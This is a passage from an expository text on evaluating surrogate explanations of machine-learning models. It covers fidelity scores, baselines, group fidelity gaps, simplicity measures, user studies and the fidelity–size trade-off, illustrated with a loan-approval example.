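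Skill depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the reference gives every applicant a 0.5 probability of approval instead of a definite answer. Its squared disagreement with the lender is then 0.25 in every case. The tree's average is also 0.25, because it matches the lender in six of the eight cases, so its skill falls to zero. If the tree outputs the approval rates in its two leaves (0.75 and 0.25) instead of definite answers, its average squared disagreement drops to 0.1875 and its skill rises to 0.25. The same split on income can therefore have a skill of 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so a skill score means little unless the analyst names the reference and the form of the outputs.

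R² is a skill score with the black box's average output as the reference, so it needs no separate baseline. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) use a similar ratio in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, a method that replaces hundreds of local surrogates with a handful. They choose the handful partly by the fraction by which it reduces a baseline loss. They combine this with coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one chosen surrogate comes within a set tolerance of the black box. Coverage is useful when small errors don't matter to the user but large ones do.

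A constant is an easy reference to beat. Two competent models of the same outcome will agree on many cases because both are often right, even if neither has learned from the other. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing surrogates with interpretable models trained directly on the data. Such a model can also serve as the reference in a skill score. If a small tree trained on actual loan repayments matches the lender's black box as well as the surrogate tree does, the surrogate has captured little particular to the black box.

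Papers that propose new surrogate methods often use older methods as the baseline. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, reports that its local surrogates had significantly smaller errors than LIME's on every dataset and classifier it tested. Such comparisons can rank the methods, but all of them could still match the black box poorly near the inputs that matter.

### The same surrogate on different inputs

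The lender's tree is always right about applicants who have exactly one of the two other advantages (no debt and long employment), because the lender's decision on them depends entirely on income. When an applicant has both or neither, income makes no difference to the decision, and the tree is right half the time. Each group makes up half of the eight combinations, so the tree is right 75% of the time overall.

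Real applicants may not divide evenly. For example, people with long employment may also tend to have no debt, in which case the tree would match the lender more often. The tree's fidelity therefore depends on the mix of applicants, even if the tree and the lender stay the same.

| Share of applicants with both advantages or neither | Tree's agreement | Constant's agreement | Tree's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
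| 20% | 90% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |

(The table assumes that the combinations within each kind stay equally common.)

Burger gives the general formula. If the analyst divides the inputs into regions A₁ to A_K, then

D_μ(g, f) = Σ μ(A_k) × D_k(g, f),

where μ(A_k) is the share of inputs in region k and D_k is the disagreement within it. A region with few inputs hardly affects the total, even if the surrogate fails there completely. For a local surrogate, the region around the explained input is often one of these.

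Burger tested this on an artificial problem with two features and two classes. The black box was a neural network trained on 2,000 points. The 50 inputs to explain were near its decision boundary, where it predicted a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger drew 3,000 points from a normal distribution around it, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on those points, and scored this surrogate on another 4,500 points from the same distribution.

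| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The constant was the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. Over the whole neighbourhood, the surrogates' squared error relative to the network was about a quarter of the constant's, but close to the explained input it was about three quarters. At the explained input, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so if the network gave a probability of 0.5, the surrogate might give 0.69 or 0.31. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its decisions made almost no difference.

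The experiment's design favours a large gap. Burger chose inputs on the network's decision boundary, where the probability changes fastest, and the clouds were wide compared with the pattern in the data. The surrogates also didn't give nearby points extra weight, whereas LIME would. A different design could make the gap much smaller, but the overall score alone would not show how large it is. People who are narrowly refused a loan are also close to the boundary, and they perhaps have the most use for an explanation.

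An easy way to break the score down for a surrogate tree is to report fidelity for each leaf. *ReasonX* attaches to each leaf an estimate of the probability that the black box gives the same answer, so someone who follows a path through the tree gets a score for cases like their own. But these scores only reveal differences in fidelity along features that the tree tests. Both leaves of the lender's tree have a fidelity of 75%, and nothing in the tree shows that its errors depend on debt and employment.

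### Inputs that could not exist

Many evaluations, like the local methods themselves, use generated inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, measures local fidelity on artificial data around each input. The black box returns an output for any numbers in the right format, including a negative age, and agreement on such an input counts as much as agreement on a real one.

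Burger measured how often this happens using Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use to test income prediction. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations by adding random noise to five numerical features (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours). Burger then checked the variations against a few physical constraints, such as no negative ages, gains or losses and no more than 168 working hours in a week. When the noise was independent for each feature, 72.9% of the variations broke at least one constraint, compared with 73.2% when the noise preserved the correlations between features.

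The violations occur because most people have no capital gains or losses, so both values are zero. Adding random noise makes each value negative half the time, and at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Resampling similar real people instead of adding noise produced no violations.

The 73% figure does not apply to LIME in general. When Burger ran LIME's own generator on six features from the Adult dataset that didn't include capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of the generated records broke a physical constraint. But a detector that flagged 10% of real records as unusual flagged 36% of the generated ones.

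Unusual combinations are a different problem from impossible values. In a breast cancer dataset, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual pairs 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, both rates were about 7%. Preserving correlations can therefore reduce unusual combinations but leave impossible values, as happened with the Adult records.

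It is less clear how much fitting a surrogate on unrealistic inputs reduces its fidelity on realistic ones. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure with several sources of inputs to fit surrogates to a random forest for another 250 Adult cases. Each surrogate was scored on the 50 most similar real people held back from fitting. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and forest was 0.0172 with LIME's own generator and 0.0064 with resampled real people. Unrealistic records may not explain this difference, because LIME's generator also spreads its inputs more widely. When Burger shuffled the features of the resampled people, which broke up real combinations, disagreement hardly changed. But this was a mild test, because the shuffled records came from similar people and few of them looked unusual. Shuffling did change which feature ranked first in 16% to 20% of explanations, compared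 with 8% when Burger drew a new sample.

Unrealistic generated inputs can be legitimate. An engineer who wants to know how a model handles corrupted data needs inputs that no real person would produce. But an applicant who wants to understand a refusal needs a surrogate that matches the model on people who could exist, and a score measured on records with negative capital gains is poor evidence that it does.

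### Gaps between groups of people

Regions of the input space often correspond to groups of people, so a surrogate can match a black box well for some groups and badly for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured these differences, which they call fidelity gaps. One of their measures is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, and another is the difference between overall fidelity and fidelity for the group where it is lowest.

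The researchers used four datasets: Adult, and three for predicting whether law students will pass the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients will die, and whether defendants will reoffend. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression as black boxes, then explained both with local and global surrogates. They used separate data for training the black box, training the surrogate and testing. Neither the black boxes nor the surrogates received a person's group as an input, except where the researchers specified it. The table gives the average gap between groups in how often the surrogate's label matches the black box's, in percentage points.

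| Dataset and groups | LIME, neural network | LIME, logistic regression | Small tree, neural network | Small tree, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Law students, by race | 12.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Average fidelity was above 85% for all the local surrogates, so the average alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. Among law students, LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students overall. LIME's fidelity gaps between groups were mostly small when the black box was a logistic regression, probably because a linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, since its explanation then reproduces the black box's output exactly, but it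 had gaps when it used fewer features.

The group with the lowest surrogate fidelity was not always the minority. On Adult, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other. This is possible only if the sex with lower fidelity makes up about two thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men. An auditor should therefore not assume which group has the worse surrogate, though it can be the group already at greater risk. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of "double jeopardy", in which the patients most exposed to discriminatory medical predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

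A gap in fidelity between groups can be large on one measure and small on another. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random case the black box labels positive above a random case it labels negative. For LIME and the neural network on Adult, the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points in label agreement but only 3.0 in AUROC. A surrogate can rank people in nearly the same order as the black box and still place many of them on the wrong side of the threshold. For the tree that imitated the logistic regression on intensive-care patients, the gap was 1.2 points in label agreement and 8.1 in AUROC. When the black box predicts very few deaths, a surrogate can match most labels without ranking patients well.

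Fidelity gaps between groups also matter when someone uses a surrogate to check a black box for discrimination. A common check is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's parity gap differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the groups' mean errors. A group's mean error is the average of g(x) − f(x) over its members, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a surrogate's approval rate is 3 percentage points too high for women and 1 point too low for men, it misstates the parity gap by 4 points.

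Because errors can cancel in this way, a surrogate can pass the fairness check and still explain one group's decisions badly. Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants from one town have both or neither of the other advantages, compared with 20% from another town. The tree's fidelity is then 60% in the first town and 90% in the second. But both the tree and the lender approve half the applicants in each town, so the tree gives the correct parity gap of zero. An auditor who only wants approval rates could use the tree safely, but it would often explain the decisions about the first town's applicants incorrectly.

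Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases the surrogates had got wrong. This narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training the small trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law-school admissions officer who relied on the explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. The size of this effect is uncertain because the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

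Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes of these gaps between groups in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They generated data with known properties, trained models on it, and explained the models with LIME. The gaps grew when the training data left out part of one group's range, when a feature had a different relationship to the outcome in each group, and when the black box lacked a relevant feature. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Some of the gap therefore comes from the data and the black box, so changing the surrogate method may not remove it.

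Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to text. They applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models, partly on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations of significantly different quality for male and female sentences, even when the models had trained only on balanced data. Their faithfulness tests removed or masked the highest-scoring words and measured the change in the model's output, so the results support the general concern but don't measure how closely a surrogate agrees with the black box. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce group differences during training, but evaluates explanations by whether they match the words people marked as important.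 A model can rely on the wrong words, and a faithful explanation would show this, so a closer match with people's choices would not show that fidelity gaps had closed.

### How widely people use these scores

Fidelity is one of the most common ways to evaluate explanations without people. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that had introduced an evaluation metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Thirty-four of the publications proposed metrics that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, which ties for fourth-largest group. Only three proposed metrics that compare the two models' internal workings. These counts exclude publications that only used existing metrics, so they understate how many have used one.

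The 34 publications measure the match in different ways. DFKI's catalogue, which presents the review's results online, lists accuracy, F1 score, mean squared error, correlation and several other measures under the same heading. These measures can conflict. For example, a surrogate whose outputs are always half the black box's has a perfect correlation with it but a large squared error. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score, and they advise comparing explanations with naive or random baselines. They are also concerned that fitting a surrogate often optimises the same quantity that the evaluation then measures. A high score then confirms that the fitting worked, but is weaker evidence that the explanation is good in other respects.

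Software has made the simplest measures routine. A developer of the interpret-community toolkit wrote on GitHub in 2022 that it scores surrogates by accuracy for classification and R² for regression. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a Surrogacy Efficacy Score, which comes from *Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023). It is calculated by fitting a decision tree of depth 3 to a model's predictions. For classification, the score is how often the tree's labels match the model's, so higher is better. For regression, it is a percentage error, so lower is better. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean a close match for a classifier but a poor one for a regression model.

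The OECD's listing wrongly describes the score as a measure of how reliable a surrogate is "relative to true outcomes". The formula compares the surrogate with the black-box model's predictions. The OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools in its catalogue, so a listing is evidence of interest in the score but not of its quality.

Munoz and colleagues' results show what a baseline would add. On the Adult dataset, their surrogate trees agreed with a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model (another combination of many trees) on 93.1%, 90.3% and 94.7% of cases. The paper gives no baseline, but the models' accuracy, precision and recall imply that each classified only 18% to 20% of people as high earners. A constant answer of "low income" would therefore agree with them about 80% of the time. If the scores all come from the same people, the trees' skill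 is about 0.65, 0.52 and 0.71. Despite its 90.3% agreement, the random forest's tree still disagrees with the forest almost half as often as the constant answer would.

### What a fidelity report should state

A report should first state that it compares the surrogate with the black box, not with the true outcomes. It should then name the outputs it compares, the formula, and whether high or low values are good. It should also give the reference predictor's score next to the surrogate's, so readers can work out the skill.

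A report of fidelity should describe the test inputs in as much detail as the scoring formula, including where they came from, how many there were, how common each kind was, and whether the analyst held them out from fitting. If a surrogate matches an admissions committee on 93 of 100 randomly chosen files, its fidelity on all such files could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Even a perfect score on a test set does not prove that two models always agree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that deciding whether a single tree always gives the same answer as a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

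For a local surrogate, Burger recommends reporting fidelity both across the neighbourhood and close to the explained input, along with the share of generated inputs that break known constraints. Because the relative importance of these measures depends on the application, Burger advises against combining them into one number and gives no universal pass mark. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity separately for each group and telling users about any gaps. The score for a group with few members in the test data will be uncertain, so the group's size should also be reported.

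A short paragraph can report all this for the lender's tree: "The tree matches the lender's decision in 6 of the 8 possible combinations of three features (75%), counting each combination once. Approving everyone would match 4 of 8, so the tree's skill is 0.5. Both errors are among the four combinations in which an applicant has both or neither of the other two advantages. We do not know how common each combination is among real applicants, so 75% is not an estimate of the tree's fidelity for them."

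## Measuring how simple a surrogate is, and whether people agree

A surrogate with high fidelity may still be too large to read, so evaluators also report a simplicity score, usually a count of the surrogate's parts. The count is exact, but it measures ease of understanding only if people find surrogates with fewer parts easier to understand. Experimental evidence for this is mixed.

### Counting the parts of a model

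The usual counts for a tree are its depth and its number of leaves. Some researchers count all the nodes instead, which gives the same ranking as counting leaves if every test has two outcomes. Average path length is the number of tests that a typical input goes through:

average path length = Σ p_l × d_l.

The sum is over the leaves, where p_l is the share of inputs that end at leaf l and d_l is that leaf's depth. Another measure is the number of distinct features the tree tests, which can be small even if the tree is large.

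For a set of rules, researchers count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or all the conditions together. For a linear model, they count the non-zero weights, which is the number of features that affect the output. LIME caps this count at K.

These measures can rank two surrogates differently. The lender from the earlier example approves anyone with at least two of three advantages (high income, no debt and long employment). A balanced tree might test income first, then debt for applicants with a high income and employment for everyone else, and approve those who pass the second test. A chain-shaped tree might first reject everyone without a high income, then approve the remaining applicants who have no debt, and test employment only for those with debt. The table compares these two trees with the one-split tree and with the five-split tree that reproduces the lender's rule exactly.

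| Tree | Depth | Leaves | Average path length | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chain | 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Exact | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |

The balanced tree is simpler than the chain by depth, but the chain is simpler by average path length, and they tie on the other two measures. The chain and the exact tree have the same depth, even though the exact tree has two more leaves.

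The average path lengths are calculated as if all eight combinations of features were equally common. If 90% of applicants had a high income and half of them had no debt, the chain's average path length would rise to 2.35 and the balanced tree would be simpler on that measure too. Unlike the other counts, average path length therefore depends on the evaluation distribution, as fidelity does.

None of these measures can compare a tree with a linear model. The lender's rule can also be written as three rules of two conditions each, or as a linear model that gives one point for each advantage and approves at two points. The tree, the rules and the linear model all match the lender in every case, yet their sizes are six leaves, three rules and three weights. A reader follows a tree by answering questions and a linear model by adding up numbers, so a number of leaves can't be converted into an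 equivalent number of weights. Even among linear models, the number of weights doesn't fully measure simplicity, because weights of 1 are easier to add in one's head than weights such as 0.37 and −1.24.

### What extra parts cost the reader

A tree with 5 nodes is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that it is less clear whether a designer should first remove nodes or shorten the average path. They ran six experiments on a related question about rule sets. They wrote the rules by hand about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

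The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long on an answer. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference. In the two experiments on length, one about food and one about medicine, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line, so going from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant in only one of the two cases. In the other experiments, each new concept added about six seconds, and repeating the same condition on several lines had no significant effect.

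Lage and colleagues also compared rule sets that define a name for a repeated combination of conditions with rule sets that write out the conditions every time. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out, even though this made the lines longer. A method that shortens its rules by defining new terms could therefore score better on conditions per rule and still slow readers down.

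None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rule sets by taking longer. Participants also rated the slower rule sets as harder to use, but they earned a fixed amount for the task, so they may have disliked anything that took up their time.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) obtained similar results for trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* Their online survey used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of the 69 people who answered the first set of questions, 52 (students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists) finished the survey. They classified animals, worked out which features would have to change to put an animal in another class, checked statements against a tree, and looked for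 exceptions such as birds that cannot fly.

Speed depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read to answer the question. In the classification task, one more level made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but mainly on harder questions. The number of leaves mattered more when people were looking for exceptions, because they had to scan the whole tree.

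Again, size had no significant effect on accuracy. In the classification task, 97.6% of answers were correct, which left almost no room for a difference. In the search for exceptions, only 72.8% were correct, with experts scoring 89% and students 64%. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall as people had to read further down, so a larger survey might have found an effect.

Both studies support the assumption that smaller models are easier to use, but mostly by showing that people read them faster. Saving a few seconds per case could matter to a loan officer with a long queue, but would hardly matter to a regulator who spends a week on one model.

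### The Cardiff experiment on surrogate depth

Those participants read trees and rules as standalone models. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (2022), Zhang, Hall and colleagues from Cardiff University and Airbus instead presented trees as surrogates for an AI. They concluded that deeper surrogate trees made the AI more interpretable and increased trust in it, which seems to contradict using depth as a penalty.

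Fifty-seven psychology undergraduates learned to tell which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that an AI could do this almost perfectly and asked them to do as well. Three groups had a surrogate tree of depth 1, 2 or 3 on the screen, and a control group had none. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without. The tree groups then did another round without feedback or a tree.

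The researchers recorded accuracy and decision time. They also asked students to rate their understanding, the tree's explanation and their trust on scales from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | measured | much higher with a tree than without, but very similar at all three depths |
| Decision time | measured | about three times as long at depth 3 as at depth 1 |
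| Understanding | reported | higher with deeper trees (p < 0.001) |
| Trust in the AI | reported | higher with deeper trees (p = 0.02) |
| Trust in the tree | reported | higher with deeper trees (p = 0.001) |

Students with the deepest tree rated their understanding of the AI higher, but they classified wines no more accurately and took much longer. The conclusion about interpretability therefore comes from the ratings.

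The understanding score is also an average of seven questions, three of which were about how accurate, complete and detailed the tree's explanation was. A tree of depth 3 is more detailed than a tree of depth 1, so it could score higher even if students understood it no better. The researchers used depth to vary fidelity, so students may also have rated the deeper trees higher for matching the AI more closely. The experiment cannot separate a preference for larger trees from a preference for more faithful ones.

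The accuracy results have limits too. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy had reached a ceiling because students took as much time as they needed to get the answer right. With only about 15 students at each depth, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. All three trees were also small, and the researchers expect performance to start falling at some greater depth, as readers tire and each extra decision point adds a chance of error.

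Using the smallest possible surrogate may lower people's trust in the AI. Students who saw a tree of depth 1 or 2 generally trusted the AI less than the control group, who had no explanation, perhaps because a very simple tree makes a capable AI look crude. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that trust was high at depth 3 because students who had worked hard to use the tree may have wanted to believe that the effort was worthwhile.

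### Smaller linear models and better decisions

The clearest evidence that size affects measured understanding comes from linear models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked.

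The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw this formula were the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw none. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, had the same result. For these models, fewer non-zero weights went with better simulatability.

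However, better understanding did not lead to better decisions. The model's estimates were more accurate than the participants' own, so participants would have made better estimates by following it more closely. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

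The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's price for it is about $1.5 million, which is far too high, because the formula adds the full amount for every bathroom and does not take into account the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and the number of features made little difference.

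Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights drew attention away from the apartment's odd layout. Their later experiments support this. The gap disappeared when people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message warned them that the layout was unusual. So people can find a small model easy to predict and still need other help to notice its mistakes.

### Simplified tasks and ratings

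In most of these experiments, people had to predict what a model would do. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from such simplified tasks carry over to real decisions. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

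In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people made the judgement themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. The table compares the two explanations.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
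| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the simplified task did not indicate that one explanation would help people catch more of the AI's errors. Trust was also misleading, because people in the real task put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, although they were worse at spotting its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

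They attribute the difference to the effort each task requires. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a real decision they can simply accept the recommendation. A small follow-up study is consistent with this. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task.

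Neither explanation was a surrogate, and the researchers did not vary size, so the experiment did not directly test whether small trees are better. But it does limit what we can conclude from the other studies, because Lage and colleagues, Piltaver and colleagues and the Cardiff team all gave people tasks that encouraged or required them to read the model. A doctor in a busy clinic may not look at the tree at all, in which case a smaller tree would help only if it made the doctor more likely to read it.

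Another problem with using trust to measure understanding is that a false explanation can increase it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies which found that results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance often differ.

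Some recent studies record understanding and trust separately. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and used a surrogate tree to work out the next move. The researchers recorded how often people were right and how long they took, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree. This design can identify people who trust a tree they misread. But the study used only one tree, so it cannot show how tree size affects the results. It also measured how well people read the surrogate, not how well they could predict the game-playing model it imitates. The questions in Bastani and colleagues' test have the same limitation.

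### Where a count is a reasonable proxy

Size measures are still useful in practice. They cost far less than studies with readers, and everyone who counts a tree's leaves gets the same answer. A fitting algorithm can also use the count to choose among thousands of candidate trees. The important question is whether the count at least ranks similar models correctly by simplicity.

Piltaver and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. They asked respondents to rate how easy 11 trees were to understand, then compared the average ratings with several measures of size. Rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.88 with the number of nodes, but only 0.57 with depth, the proxy in Molnar's example. With 11 trees, that last correlation is not statistically significant. Some of the trees had three or four branches at each test, which makes a tree shallower without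 removing any leaves. Depth might predict difficulty better among surrogates that use only two-way tests.

Direct comparisons gave similar results. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour the smaller tree, a tree with 4 leaves scored 1.92 against one with 10. Two trees with 9 leaves each but depths of 2 and 4 were rated almost equally, at 0.15. Although these are ratings, they agree in direction with the response times for extra leaves. They apply to trees with up to about 11 leaves, and the authors advise caution about larger ones.

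A count also misses differences in presentation that mattered to respondents in the same survey. They preferred a tree drawn as a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, a bigger difference than between trees with 4 and 10 leaves. They preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54 points. To compare the sizes of two surrogates fairly, an evaluation should therefore present both in the same style, with equally clear names.

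The choice of measure should also reflect what the reader will do with the tree. A customer who wants to know why a lender refused a loan reads one path, so the length of that path matters more than the number of leaves. An auditor looking for unusual treatment has to read the whole tree, so the number of leaves is more relevant. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of the depths of all the leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of inputs that reach it, the sum is the average path length. An analyst could instead give more weight to the decisions that matter most, such as refusals.

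Comparisons between different kinds of model are much less reliable. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested people with rules from decision trees, feature weights, and a combination of the two. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect on the results, and the better format depended on the data. For wine quality, people who had learned from weights were more accurate than those who had learned from rules once the explanation was hidden. For mushrooms, people with rules were more accurate than people with weights while the explanation was on the screen. The paper suggests this was partly because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer leaves.

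Older results also show that a model's format can matter more than its size. In Bastani and colleagues' study, students read a 31-node tree more accurately than a much shorter rule list. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), people did best with decision tables, which set out every combination of conditions in a grid. Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants in that experiment were business students who had never used any of the formats, so experienced analysts might do better with something else. To claim that a surrogate tree is easier to understand than a linear surrogate, an evaluator needs to test both with the people who will use them.

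## The trade-off between fidelity and interpretability

A larger surrogate can match the black box more closely, but it takes longer to read. An analyst can measure this trade-off by finding the most faithful surrogate at each size and plotting fidelity against size. For decision trees, the curve shows how much fidelity each extra leaf or level could add, which ranges from nothing to a great deal.

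### The best fidelity at each size

The lender in the earlier examples approves anyone with at least two of three advantages (high income, no debt and long employment). The table shows the highest fidelity a tree can reach with a limit on its depth or number of leaves, if all eight combinations of having or lacking these advantages are equally common.

| Limit | Best fidelity with at most this depth | Best fidelity with at most this many leaves |
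|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The tree's accuracy stays at 75% when its depth increases from 1 to 2, then rises to 100% at depth 3. After two tests, half of the applicants have passed one and failed the other, and the lender's decision on them depends entirely on the third feature. A tree of depth 2 doesn't test that feature, so it is right for only half of these applicants.

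When size is measured by the number of leaves, the chain-shaped tree from the previous section is a compromise between size and fidelity. It has four leaves and matches the lender 87.5% of the time, because it gets every high-income applicant right and makes one error among the rest. The balanced tree also has four leaves but matches the lender only 75% of the time. An analyst who measured size by depth alone would see no option between 75% and 100%.

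A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no other surrogate beats it on fidelity or simplicity without being worse on the other. The balanced tree is not Pareto-optimal, because the one-split tree has the same fidelity with less depth and fewer leaves. Several trees can also share the same point on the Pareto curve. Trees that split once, on income, debt or employment, all have two leaves and 75% fidelity, but each would give a rejected applicant a different reason. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as structural similarity to the black box.

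### Three ways to choose a point

An analyst can set a size limit and take the most faithful surrogate within it, or set a fidelity floor and take the smallest surrogate that reaches it. The third option is a weighted sum, which subtracts a penalty for size from the fidelity:

score = fidelity − λ × size.

Here λ is how much fidelity the analyst would give up to remove one leaf. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes such constraints and penalties as alternative ways to state the problem, and the right one depends on what the user needs.

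For the lender, a limit of three leaves gives the two-leaf tree, because a third leaf would not improve it. A floor of 80% gives the four-leaf tree, and a floor of 90% gives the exact tree with six leaves. The weighted sum is less predictable. The six-leaf tree scores highest with a penalty of 5 percentage points per leaf, and the two-leaf tree scores highest with a penalty of 7 points. The four-leaf tree never has the highest score alone. It ties with the other two at a penalty of exactly 6.25 points, and if it were even slightly less faithful, no penalty would select it. In general, a weighted sum cannot select a point that lies below the straight line between two others on the curve, even if that point is Pareto-optimal and suits the user best.

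A size limit is practical when the reader's time or the space for the explanation is fixed, as in a letter to a rejected customer. TREPAN limits size, as does LIME in practice, although LIME's formal objective is a weighted sum. However, a size limit doesn't guarantee any level of fidelity. A minimum fidelity requirement is safer for an auditor who will rely on the surrogate's predictions, but the resulting tree may be too large to read.

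A weighted sum of fidelity and tree size requires a penalty for each leaf, and studies of readers have not established how large it should be. Lage and colleagues measured how many more seconds readers need when an explanation has an extra line. Converting those seconds into percentage points of fidelity depends on how much harm a wrong explanation does, which differs between a film recommendation and a medical diagnosis.

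The size term can also include preferences about features. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) score a tree's simplicity mainly by how few nodes it uses, then add points for features the user prefers. In one example, about an aircraft's vision system during taxiing, a test on the time of day earns four points and a test on the type of cloud earns one.

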